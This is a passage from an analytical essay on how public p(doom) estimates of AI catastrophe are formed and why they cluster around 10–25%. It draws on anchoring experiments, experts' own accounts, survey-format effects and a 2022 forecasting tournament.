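Their 2006 paper is more relevant to p(doom) because it deals with forecasts on a continuous scale. Suppose the accepted estimate is 5% and a forecaster's private evidence alone suggests 50%. If the two deserve equal weight, the honest forecast is 27.5%. An audience that assumes the forecast is honest can infer that the private evidence suggested 50%. But the forecaster's own best guess is 27.5%, so evidence suggesting 50% will probably look like a large error. To appear well informed, the forecaster wants the audience to infer evidence suggesting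 27.5%, and therefore says 16.25%.

That is the same public figure as in the averaging example. A person who defers to others believes 16.25% after considering their views, whereas the person protecting a reputation believes 27.5%. Honest private answers could reveal this difference, but their public statements can't.

But reputation doesn't always favour moderation. In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins, a forecast further from the accepted figure has fewer rivals. In the same example, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula for such a contest gives 32.8%, which is more extreme than the honest 27.5%. Forecasters who know they are talented also have a reason to exaggerate, because talented people's honest forecasts vary more. The studies of company earnings forecasts that Ottaviani and Sørensen review found exaggeration rather than herding.

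Most of these models assume that the audience eventually learns the outcome, so they need some adjustment for AI catastrophe. After human extinction, nobody would be left to reward accurate forecasters, and survival would be only weak evidence against a forecast of 15%. Audiences must instead judge people by their arguments, their other predictions and how reasonable their numbers sound. Espinosa and Ray (2022), in *Too Good To Be True?*, model an evaluator who distrusts extreme signals in both directions and keeps only people whose signals fall in between. An audience that considers 0% complacent and 99% fanatical would reward a figure between 10% and 25%, whereas a podcast host looking for a striking guest might prefer someone who says 99%.

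Some people also want their forecast to influence what others do. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2011) includes this kind of bias in its framework, alongside herding and exaggeration. A campaigner for a ban would have a reason to state a higher p(doom), and a company seeking lighter regulation would have a reason to state a lower one, so this bias could make public estimates diverge.

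Private beliefs may later change to match public statements. *The evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (2024) describes models in which people can come to believe the publicly stated opinion if they are open to influence and the pressure to conform is low. Above a certain level of pressure, they state it without believing it. This can produce pluralistic ignorance, in which many people privately reject a view they all appear to share.

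The obvious test for this, comparing named with anonymous answers, is imperfect. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite an analysis which found that professional forecasters in an anonymous survey faced incentives similar to those in named surveys. A person who has defended a number in public may also repeat it in private out of habit.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Anchoring, like averaging, can produce a final estimate between a person's own judgement and a number they have heard, but it can happen even when the number contains no information. Deferring to a respected expert's 10% may be reasonable, whereas a 10% that appears only as an example in a question should have no effect. Laboratory experiments can separate anchoring from averaging by choosing the number at random, which interviews with famous people can't do.

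Round numbers are weaker evidence of anchoring than they seem, because almost everyone rounds. Ordinary rounding should produce many answers at 5%, 30% and 50% as well as at 10% and 20%. Anchoring on familiar p(doom) figures should produce extra answers at the numbers people have heard, especially among those who heard them before answering. In the table below, averaging and the wish to fit in are both forms of social conformity.

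| Explanation | Direction of movement | Private and public figures | Round numbers | People at the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence, read in the same way | Everyone the same way, by the same log-odds | Move together | Only ordinary rounding | Move as far as others in log-odds, but little in percentage points |
| Exchange of private evidence | Towards each other if the evidence conflicts; possibly beyond the starting range if it agrees | Move together | Only ordinary rounding | Move if they learn something new and trust its source |
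| Anchoring | Towards a number already heard, from both sides | Both shift | Too many answers at the numbers heard | Move unless their views are firm |
| Averaging with others | Towards other people's estimates, never outside the starting range | Both shift, but the independent impression stays | Only ordinary rounding | Stay only if stubborn or not listening |
| Cascade | Later people copy earlier ones | Both follow the crowd | Coarse figures make copying easier | Few remain, but new public evidence can reverse the trend |
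| Wish to fit in | Public figures move towards what the audience accepts | Public figure is closer to the accepted one than private belief is | Vague or coarse figures are likely | Stay if their audience accepts extreme views |
| Wish to stand out | Public figures move away from the accepted one | Public figure is more extreme than private belief | Unusual figures may attract attention | Become more extreme or more numerous |

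## How people say they chose their figures

Formal models make different predictions about what people believe and what they say in public, but outsiders can rarely see the difference unless someone describes it, as a few people have. Each account covers one person or a small circle, often from memory, so it can suggest that something happens but not how common it is.

These accounts are most useful for separating conformity of belief, where other people's opinions change what a person thinks, from conformity of speech, where they change only what the person says.

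| Account | What it describes | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2024 | Above 50% on his own impression, 10–20% after weighing other views | Conformity of belief, and some of speech |
| Scott Alexander, 2026 | Rounding to 20%, and possibly being too attached to that number | Conformity of speech, possibly of belief |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | Combining several rough probabilities into about 20% | Neither |
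| A forum commenter near 5% | Deferring in part to more worried experts | Conformity of belief |
| Rob Bensinger, 2021 | Other people publishing figures that were too low | Conformity of speech |
| A commenter on a 2021 survey | Giving lower figures to people whom high ones might put off | Conformity of speech |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | Executives softening their wording in the press | Conformity of speech |

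### Hinton's two figures

In his June 2024 question session with METR, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

He conforms partly in what he says, since he usually keeps the higher figure to himself. But he seems to have meant mainly that he conforms in what he believes, since he treats the lower figure as more plausible. Someone who only wanted to sound moderate would have had no reason to reveal the higher figure. He didn't say which figure he would bet on, though, and he may never have had to choose.

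Deferring like this can be rational, because other experts may have noticed something he missed. If the people he knows average 5% and he averages percentages, he must give his own 50% between a ninth and a third of the weight to reach 10–20%. That is generous for one expert among dozens, though modest for a founder of the field. The result also depends on whose estimates he counts. Yann LeCun's is below 0.01% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's is above 95%, so the two average about 48% and would barely change his estimate.

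When experts adjust their stated figures out of deference to others, listeners lose information. Suppose two experts both privately lean towards 50%, but both say 15% out of deference. Each takes the other's 15% for an independent judgement and sees a reason to go lower still, although both leaned towards 50% from the start. Readers may also get only half of Hinton's answer. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes his figure of more than 50% and omits the 10–20%, while Axios gives only the 10–20%.

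Hinton has since explained the same range in other ways. In a 2025 interview covered by Fortune, he said he agreed with Elon Musk on 10–20%, called it a "wild guess", and thought experts would agree only on something between 1% and 99%. In another interview, transcribed by The Singju Post, he called LeCun's and Yudkowsky's positions extreme and placed the probability somewhere between them. He said he often gives 10 to 20%, but "that's just gut". In September 2026, according to 凤凰网, he said the probability was hard to estimate because people had never seen a technology that might soon be smarter than they are.

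A month later Hinton gave another account. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the 10–20% figure was "not grounded on science". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’* that Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison works just as well with 5% or 50%, so it can't explain why he chose 10%.

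Hinton's reasons have changed more than his range has. His explanations are compatible, since a gut feeling can take other people's opinions into account, but he may have become used to the range and explained it with whatever reasons came to mind. His 2024 account is the most informative because it includes a separate private figure.

### Alexander's round number

In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander says he thinks his real figure is a few points above 20% if there is no pause in AI development, and a few points below if there may be one. He rounds both to 20% because critics "get mad if you offer excessively specific probabilities like 18%". He concedes that he may be too attached to a number with "socially useful properties", such as not sounding too high or too low.

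Rounding 18% to 20% is conformity of speech, but it's a change of only 0.06 units of log-odds. Over-attachment would matter more because it would affect what he believes. It might help explain why he didn't lower his estimate to 12% when he came to see a pause as realistic, but he also gives ordinary reasons. One is that a pause is more likely in worlds that were already safer, where it would prevent fewer catastrophes.

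12%, 18% and 20% are all within the 10–25% band, so none of this explains how his estimate came to be in that range. His attachment could also have influenced the original 20%, though he doesn't suggest this and supports that estimate with detailed arguments on both sides.

A number that sounds neither too high nor too low is useful in conversation. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write on the If Anyone Builds It website that many people in Silicon Valley seem to trade p(doom) figures "a bit like baseball cards". Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation among the common reasons for making predictions. People who want a number mainly for small talk have little reason to work it out carefully, and it is easiest to repeat one they have heard.

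Alexander also writes that most of the smartest alignment specialists are much more pessimistic than he is, while ordinary people and most other AI experts are on the optimistic side. He gives the two groups about equal weight, so their opinions cancel out and don't move his estimate. He does defer to other forecasters about when powerful AI will arrive, partly for what he calls "cowardly" reasons. But this has little direct effect on his 20%, because that figure is for the first AIs that humans could no longer stop, whenever those arrive.

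### Bengio's calculation

Bengio's 20% came from combining rough probabilities for several steps. If each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the calculation is a simple product:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

The table below shows how sensitive such a product is to its inputs. The inputs are illustrative, not Bengio's own, and every step has the same probability for simplicity.

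| Number of steps | Probability per step that gives 20% | Result if every step is 10 points lower | Result if every step is 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44.7% | 12.1% | 29.9% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 11.4% | 32.1% |
| 4 | 66.9% | 10.5% | 34.9% |

Few people could justify choosing 58% over 48% or 68% for any of these steps, so the method isn't precise enough to distinguish 20% from 12% or 30%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith acknowledged this imprecision when he split the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070 into six steps. He gave a range of 0.1% to 40% and said he held the numbers very lightly.

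Taken at face value, Bengio's account suggests shared evidence, because he describes reasoning about the risk and not about other people's opinions. But anyone doing such a calculation can adjust the inputs, perhaps without noticing, until the total sounds sensible, so Bengio might have stopped at 20% because it was close to what his colleagues were saying.

Two of his remarks make deliberate exaggeration less likely. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying he had spent weeks asking people to convince him not to worry, "because I'll be so much happier". He also told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going really badly was unacceptable. Someone with that threshold doesn't need a figure of 20% to justify concern, and has little need to check whether the right figure is 10% or 30%.

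### Deferring at a discount

People in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, have given many p(doom) estimates and discussed some of them candidly. In one online discussion, a commenter said they found the arguments of the most worried experts persuasive and at first settled on a fairly high probability, though lower than the experts' own. They then lowered it to about 5% because they suspected that the experts' social surroundings had distorted the experts' judgement, an approach they called deferring "at a discount".

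This is conformity of belief, since the commenter was describing what they actually thought. It can also be good reasoning. People who expect a catastrophe are more likely to make a career of preventing one, so the average safety researcher is probably more worried than the evidence justifies. It is hard to choose how much to discount their estimates for this. In this case the discount brought the commenter's estimate below the 10–25% range, so deferring to others doesn't always produce a figure within it.

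The commenter also saw that discounting gives experts a reason to exaggerate. If a listener divides every figure by four, they will take an expert's 20% as 5%, and the expert would have to say 80% to convince them of 20%. Another participant agreed that the incentive could exist but didn't see people acting on it.

The same participant doubted that 5% was a real estimate. With so much uncertainty, they would have expected people's figures to range from one in 20 to one in a million, yet hardly anyone said 0.1% or 0.001%. They suspected that people used 5% to mean "can't rule it out". If so, people who want to sound slightly more worried may use 10% in a similar way. Axios makes a similar point about AI companies, where a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

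Social pressure can also raise estimates. The sceptic whose post started the discussion had noticed that people often became more worried about AI after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many AI companies and safety researchers work. He took this as a sign of social influence and felt some pressure himself to accept the prevailing arguments. Rob Bensinger of MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, replied that wider society pushes harder the other way, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds strange. In his experience, having peers to discuss it with made it easier to judge the arguments on their merits.

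Both men could be right. People who move to the Bay Area meet worried colleagues and hear new arguments at the same time, so their estimates could rise because of conformity or evidence. Many were probably more worried than average before they moved.

### Lowered public figures

Bensinger had made a related charge in 2021, accusing effective altruists of a record of "low-balling" AI risk in their public writing. One of his examples was a 2016 statement by Holden Karnofsky, who put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10%". Karnofsky was forecasting when AI would arrive, not giving a p(doom), but Bensinger's objection applies to both. Someone who publishes only a minimum anchors readers to the lowest number in the range.

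His other main example was the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which in 2017 put the risk of a severe AI catastrophe within 100 years at 1–10%. Bensinger believed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would have said more than 10% for a similar outcome. Another researcher disputed this and offered to bet against it. Bensinger then ran the 2021 survey of safety specialists, whose medians were 20% and 30%. The results partly support his claim, because at least half the respondents must have given answers well above 10%, but they can't confirm his 80% figure for 2017.

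Even if Bensinger was right about the researchers, 80,000 Hours may have honestly disagreed with them. Like the commenter whose estimate was near 5%, it had reason to discount the views of people who had chosen to work on the problem. Carlsmith, whose report had prompted Bensinger's complaint, replied that some people might give low figures to avoid looking alarmist, while others might give high ones to err on the side of caution.

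A commenter on Bensinger's survey gave more direct testimony. After talking to two people they expected high figures to put off, they noticed that their own probabilities had been "uncharacteristically low", though they hadn't done this on purpose. In an earlier survey, which they believed was anonymous, they felt uneasy about answering 65% where they expected reputable effective altruists to answer 10%, but they gave their true figures anyway.

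This is good evidence that people can conform in what they say without conforming in what they believe, since the person knew how far they were from respected colleagues and didn't change their mind. It is less direct evidence about p(doom), because the figures in the two conversations were mainly for how soon transformative AI would arrive. The commenter also admitted that anyone's estimates vary from one occasion to the next.

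If many people lowered their figures in public, anonymous surveys should give higher results than named estimates. A forum user who kept a database of estimates compared Bensinger's anonymous survey with about 15 earlier estimates, and it ranked roughly fourth highest, which fits that prediction. But three of the earlier estimates also came from anonymous surveys, and all three were notably lower. Who took part and how the question was worded may therefore matter more than anonymity.

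Bensinger also suggested that published estimates could skew low even if every one of them is sincere. People who are optimistic about AI tend to be optimistic about public debate too, so they may be more willing to publish a number. Pessimists may stay silent because they fear causing panic or don't want to spend time defending an unusual view.

### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew a much larger audience to the question of whether people in AI say publicly what they believe privately. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". A broadcast carried by TPT quoted him as saying that many executives and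 senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible". He said he heard the same people express fear in private.

If Coxon is right, the executives are conforming only in what they tell journalists and are still afraid in private. But he named nobody and gave no private figures. An executive could say 15% both in private and in public, and just sound calmer in public. Someone can also be afraid in private while holding a fairly low estimate, as Hinton's bus comparison shows. Coxon was also campaigning. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

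Hubinger, until then Coxon's colleague at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him within an hour and a half, in the post that gave the figure of more than 10%. He later added that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried instead about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI.

Hubinger's figure is only a minimum, a weakness that Bensinger complained about in 2021. If Hubinger gave a minimum to sound moderate, he was conforming in what he said, but he may simply have no more precise estimate. His post was hardly cautious in any case.

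Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected reactions from other current and former employees of AI companies. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, said Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left DeepMind in June, wrote that many researchers believe they are building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was also alarmed by the pace of progress but said he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, so lists of p(doom) figures would leave him out.

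Zeteo asked what had taken them all so long. The evidence about AI can't have changed much in a day or two, so the run of statements suggests that some people had been waiting for a colleague to speak first. But they may also have been saying the same things for years to a smaller audience. Turner wrote that his day job had been thinking about how to prevent such a disaster, and Axios pointed out that some of the most influential people in AI had long held similar views. People also chose whether to reply, and employees who thought Coxon was wrong had less reason to do so.

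Critics suspected exaggeration rather than softening. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible communications mistake or deliberate "fear marketing". Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, denied this, writing that he would give up his shares for a 1% higher chance of humanity surviving and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo doubted that they would give up their shares once the listing had made them rich.

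Alarming statements evidently didn't put investors off. After Anthropic's listing, Kennedy (2026) wrote in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that the new shareholders couldn't claim the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hadn't warned them. Their decision to invest is compatible with the marketing theory, but they may also have ignored the warnings or thought the profits were worth the risk.

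Other companies may gain more from sounding calm about AI risk. Nvidia's sales depend on AI companies continuing to expand, and *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that its CEO, Jensen Huang, called predictions of AI doom "hurtful". A developer like Anthropic has reasons to sound calm, which may reassure customers and regulators, but also to sound alarmed, which may make its technology seem powerful and the company seem honest.

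Coxon's claim suggests that executives are more worried than they sound, while the marketing theory suggests that they are less worried. A public estimate alone is not enough to establish either motive. Amodei gave his range of 10–25% in 2023, about three years before the listing, which counts against the version of the marketing theory in which he wanted to promote the shares.

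## Experiments on how the question shapes the answer

People can only report the influences they notice, so they may not mention anchoring. Experiments can detect it by randomly assigning people different versions of a question and comparing the answers.

### The wheel of fortune

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The experimenters spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100, and participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower before giving their estimates. *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* recounts that the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

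The two anchors were 55 points apart and the resulting estimates were 20 points apart, or about 36% as far. Suppose anchoring affected p(doom) estimates equally strongly and everyone had heard "15%". Someone who would otherwise have said 1% would say 6%, and someone at 90% would say 63%. Only people who started between about 7% and 31% would end up in the 10–25% band. Anchoring of this size could tighten a cluster in the middle, but it could not move extreme estimates into the band.

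Anchoring has held up well when other researchers repeated the experiments. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) retested 13 psychological effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was among the ten that replicated consistently. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review of 2,601 measured effects, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if answers follow a bell curve, someone shown a high anchor will give a higher estimate than someone shown a low one about 72% of the time.

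The review also found that the effect is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias* describes attempts to repeat an experiment in which students considered paying a price taken from the last two digits of their social security number. An attempt that used the same kind of digits succeeded, but two that rolled dice in front of the participants found no effect. Participants may ignore a number more easily if they can see that it is random.

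This weakness matters less for p(doom), because the figures people hear are not random. When Hinton says 10–20%, he is estimating the same kind of risk as his listeners, and he knows the field. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, less informative anchors had less effect. Experts' p(doom) figures should therefore be fairly strong anchors, so it is hard to tell bias from reasonable deference.

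### Anchoring in experts

Experience does not reliably protect people from anchoring. *Anchoring effect* describes a study of trial judges who had more than 15 years' experience on average. Their sentences were almost eight months longer when the prosecutor demanded 34 months rather than 12, which is again a little over a third of the gap between the anchors.

Other results are more encouraging. *Navigating Anchor Relevance Skillfully* reports two preregistered experiments in which the researchers turned some participants into "experts" at a perceptual estimation task. These participants anchored less than novices. Earlier studies disagreed on whether experts anchor less than novices, about as much, or more, so the effect of expertise isn't settled.

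The kind of knowledge people have may matter more than the amount in protecting them from anchoring. In one experiment, 52 psychology students studied either the populations or the capital cities of 12 African countries. Those who studied the populations were less influenced by anchors, even when estimating the populations of countries they hadn't studied, because they had learned roughly how large such numbers tend to be. AI researchers can't learn what a normal probability of extinction is in the same way, because there are no past cases. Their knowledge of AI may therefore do little to keep them from anchoring on a p(doom), although a firm opinion formed before they heard other people's figures might help.

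No experiment has tested whether anchoring affects the prominent people's estimates, so the case that it does rests on how other people answer other questions. Such an experiment would be difficult to run now, because the prominent people have all had years to hear the usual figures and there is no comparable group that hasn't.

### Percentages and odds

The Forecasting Research Institute found a much larger effect when it changed the format of the question. Alongside its 2022 tournament, it asked 912 college graduates to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "1-in-X" and showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

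| Format | Median for extinction from any cause | Median for extinction caused by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 5% | 2% |
| 1-in-X, with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |
| Fall in log-odds (base 10) | 5.9 | 5.8 |

Both medians fell by almost six orders of magnitude. In log-odds, that is nearly the gap between Yann LeCun's estimate of 0.01% and an estimate of 99%. Taken literally, the second set of answers implies that extinction from AI is a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president.

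The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first format and 50% in the second, so the ratio stayed roughly the same. People seem to have had a fairly stable sense of how AI compares with other dangers, but almost no idea what probability to assign to AI or to all causes.

The institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so its result doesn't show which mattered more. The format probably had some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20", so someone who wants to express a slight worry may choose a smaller probability when answering in odds. But the examples may also have acted as anchors, since several had extremely small probabilities. In an online discussion, one participant suggested giving one group the same examples as percentages, such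 as 0.0003% for lightning, and another group odds for more common events, such as 1 in 6 for a die roll. That would separate the two explanations.

In the same discussion, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, thought the format had affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most of its experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are used to converting between odds and percentages. A critic agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. If asking for odds lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by 1,000, their medians for extinction from AI would fall from 3% and 0.38% to around 1 in 300,000, about the same as the risk of dying from lightning.

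The employee's argument is stronger for someone like Hinton, who has discussed the risk for years, than for a machine learning researcher who has barely thought about it. Someone who has weighed a 10% chance of catastrophe against the benefits of AI is unlikely to say "1 in a million" just because the question has changed, but might well say "1 in 50", which is below the 10–25% band.

Tversky and Kahneman showed that even a subtle change in the question can have an effect of about that size. They asked one group to give values for 24 uncertain quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, that matched odds of 9 to 1. They then showed another group the median answers and asked for the odds. Without any bias, the second group should also have said 9 to 1, but its median answer was 3 to 1. Odds of 9 to 1 leave a 10% chance of being wrong and odds of 3 to 1 leave 25%, so the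 same judgement fell at opposite ends of the 10–25% range depending on the method.

### What happens when people hear an expert figure

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, an informal experiment from 2024, tested p(doom) directly. About 570 members of the American public took part in four polls, 500 of them in the main one. They estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated again. One argument was a control, which said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

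In the main poll, 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The real arguments raised estimates by only about 1.3 points on average. One argument was that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. It tended to lower estimates and ranked last, behind even the argument about music.

The 5% figure probably explains this. Participants' first estimates had a median of 11% and a mean of 24%, so 5% was lower than what most of them already believed. AI Impacts had included the figure to make the danger sound serious, but it reassured many readers.

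This result fits both anchoring and deference. A person at 11% might drift towards 5% because the number was in their head, or might reasonably conclude that experts know better. To tell these apart, researchers could tell one group that the 5% came from experts and show another group the same number as an irrelevant figure, such as the share of a company's staff who work in marketing. If deference explains the result, only the first group should move. Researchers could also check whether people who started below 5% moved up, because a general distrust of experts could explain a fall but not movement towards 5% from both sides.

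The sample is also small for this purpose. If the 500 people were spread evenly over the arguments, about 45 read the one about experts, and at the overall rate about 16 of them would have changed their estimate. AI Impacts called the poll "small and scrappy". In an earlier round, adding counterarguments led 21 people to lower their estimates and seven to raise them, while 12 did not change theirs, so the presentation of an argument could matter more than its content.

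People also gave substantially lower first estimates when they chose from buttons than when they used a slider or typed a number. The buttons included "below 1%" and "1–5%", which may have made low answers seem more normal. Klein and colleagues replicated a similar effect with a question about television. Fewer people said they watched more than two and a half hours a day when that was the highest option than when the options started at two and a half hours. Buttons can also make answers look clustered. AI Impacts used a button for 5–25%, which would record 6% and 24% as the same answer.

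### Fifty-fifty and one in ten

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin found that people often answer "50%" when they mean "I don't know", because "fifty-fifty" is an everyday expression for uncertainty. This produces more answers at exactly 50% than the neighbouring numbers would suggest, a surplus known as the "fifty-fifty blip".

People who answer 50% because they have no idea can push an average into the 10–25% band. If 80 people believe the risk is 5% and 20 others say 50% for this reason, the mean is 14%. The same can happen within one person's calculation. Growiec and Prettner's formula gives 19% when someone puts 50% on every step.

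People may similarly use "10%" for a danger that is serious but not expected, and some may use "5%" to mean "can't rule it out". Someone who gives a 10% chance can say that catastrophe probably won't happen and still argue that the risk warrants action. Using 10% as a label would help explain why Hinton gave the same range for extinction and for loss of control, and why AI researchers' median answer in 2023 was higher for the narrower of two questions.

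People may say "10%" the way they say "fifty-fifty", as a label rather than an estimate, but no one has tested this. People who know nothing may say 50% about almost anything, whereas those who say 10% at least believe the event is unlikely. Many people also reach 10% by rounding a real estimate, much as Scott Alexander rounds to 20%. Researchers could test the idea by asking three randomly chosen groups about the next 10, 30 and 100 years respectively. If all three groups answered 10%, that would suggest people were using the number as a label. Researchers could also ask people who say 10% whether they would be surprised to learn that the true figure was 3% or 30%.

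Splitting the question into steps can still distort the answer. Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people preferred betting on seven red marbles in a row from a bag that was 90% red, a 48% chance, to betting on an even chance. They also preferred the even chance to betting on at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, a 52% chance. In both cases, their judgments stayed too close to the probability of a single draw. People may therefore overestimate the chance of catastrophe if they imagine it as a chain of necessary steps, and underestimate it if they imagine many separate ways for it to happen.

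### Whether the figures carry any information

If wording can move estimates this much, the numbers may mean nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor make the most detailed case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with data on similar past events, a reliable model, or a record of good forecasts. Insurers have data on car accidents, and physics helps scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, but extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no accepted model.

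A good forecasting record doesn't help much either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never says less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. By the same formula, it would take about ten thousand to detect a forecaster who never went below 10%. Few people have made that many forecasts, and none of those forecasts would have been about human extinction.

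Shendruk repeated the objection in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger's post, and called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that when a famous researcher states one, only the researcher's reputation supports it. Her article also shows how easily an estimate's time span can be changed by mistake. It quotes Hubinger's figure of more than 10% "within the next decade", then cuts that period by more than half by describing the figure as the chance that AI destroys humanity by 2030.

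The main reply is that words are even less informative than numbers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith says he gives numbers because they communicate his best guesses and allow more productive disagreement than phrases like "significant risk". His own estimate rose from about 5% in 2021 to more than 10% a year later. "Significant risk" would have covered both estimates, so the phrase alone would not have shown readers the change.

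Experiments support him on communication. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, gave 1,202 people probabilities in words, numbers or both. Numbers, with or without words, improved agreement about what the probabilities meant and made low ones easier to tell from high ones. This shows that numbers convey a belief more clearly, but it isn't evidence that the belief is right.

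People can also find inconsistencies in numerical estimates that they couldn't find in the words "very unlikely". One defender of forecasting imagines a person who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand after an AI-enabled cyberattack that shut down the US power grid for a day. The person gives such an attack a 1% chance. That scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's total estimate.

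Decision-makers may also have nothing better to use than rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have to work with such estimates when doing nothing is itself a choice. It compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. Those engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

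Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting as an academic activity and object only to basing public policy on these figures. They are persuasive on that point, since a government that treated 10% and 20% as different measurements would be relying on precision that doesn't exist. Their argument is a weaker reason to be confident that the risk is small. One reader replied that uncertainty doesn't favor either side, so it can't support their claim that restricting AI is unnecessary.

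Even if a p(doom) is poor evidence about AI, it is still evidence about the person who gives it, so it makes sense to ask whether people's estimates have converged. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest one way estimates could converge without any new evidence. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, because nobody could wait to see whether humanity survived. Participants in a future tournament could read the published medians before forecasting, as LEAP panelists can. They could then be rewarded for staying close to those medians, which would narrow the range of estimates even if nobody had learned anything about the risk.

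## Experiments in which people discuss and revise their estimates

In most of the experiments above, people answered within minutes and heard little or nothing from anyone who disagreed with them. Other experiments have given people an hour, several weeks or months to hear opposing arguments and revise their estimates. If shared arguments make estimates converge, the effect should be easiest to see in these longer experiments.

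### The tournament of 2022

In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to get people to change each other's minds. The tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts in private, then revised them in teams and wrote down their reasons. Superforecasters and experts met late in the process. One participant recalled that by then they had been working for months and nobody had to post in the forum any more.

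The institute paid people for persuading others, giving cash prizes to those whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. When forecasting for years after 2030, participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast, and scored higher the closer they came. They gave these predictions separately from their own forecasts, so they could score well without moving their own forecasts towards the group's.

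Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the groups' final median estimates for two events by 2100. For AI killing more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the AI experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. For AI causing human extinction, which included any fall in the population below 5,000, the medians were 3% and 0.38%, so only the experts' 12% is in the 10–25% band.

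In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, also gave the medians from the private first stage. The table below compares them with the final medians.

| AI extinction by 2100 | First median | Final median | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | −0.31 |
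| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.12 |
| Gap between the groups | 5.5 points | 2.6 points | From 1.10 to 0.91 |

The gap more than halved in percentage points but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the superforecasters ended the debate further from the experts' starting point than they began it. If each side had given the other's view some weight, the superforecasters should have raised their estimates.

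Karger said that persuasion was "largely a wash". The superforecasters' arguments may have made the experts less worried, but so may news at the time about growing attention to AI safety. Karger also doubted the statistical significance of the change, because people who discuss their forecasts don't give independent answers.

Some of the debates show why people moved so little. In some, an expert cited the risk estimates in Toby Ord's book, and a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. These exchanges made no progress. In others, someone pointed out a fact that the other person had forgotten, and that person changed their forecast. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the superforecasters were willing to learn from experts and unwilling to defer to them.

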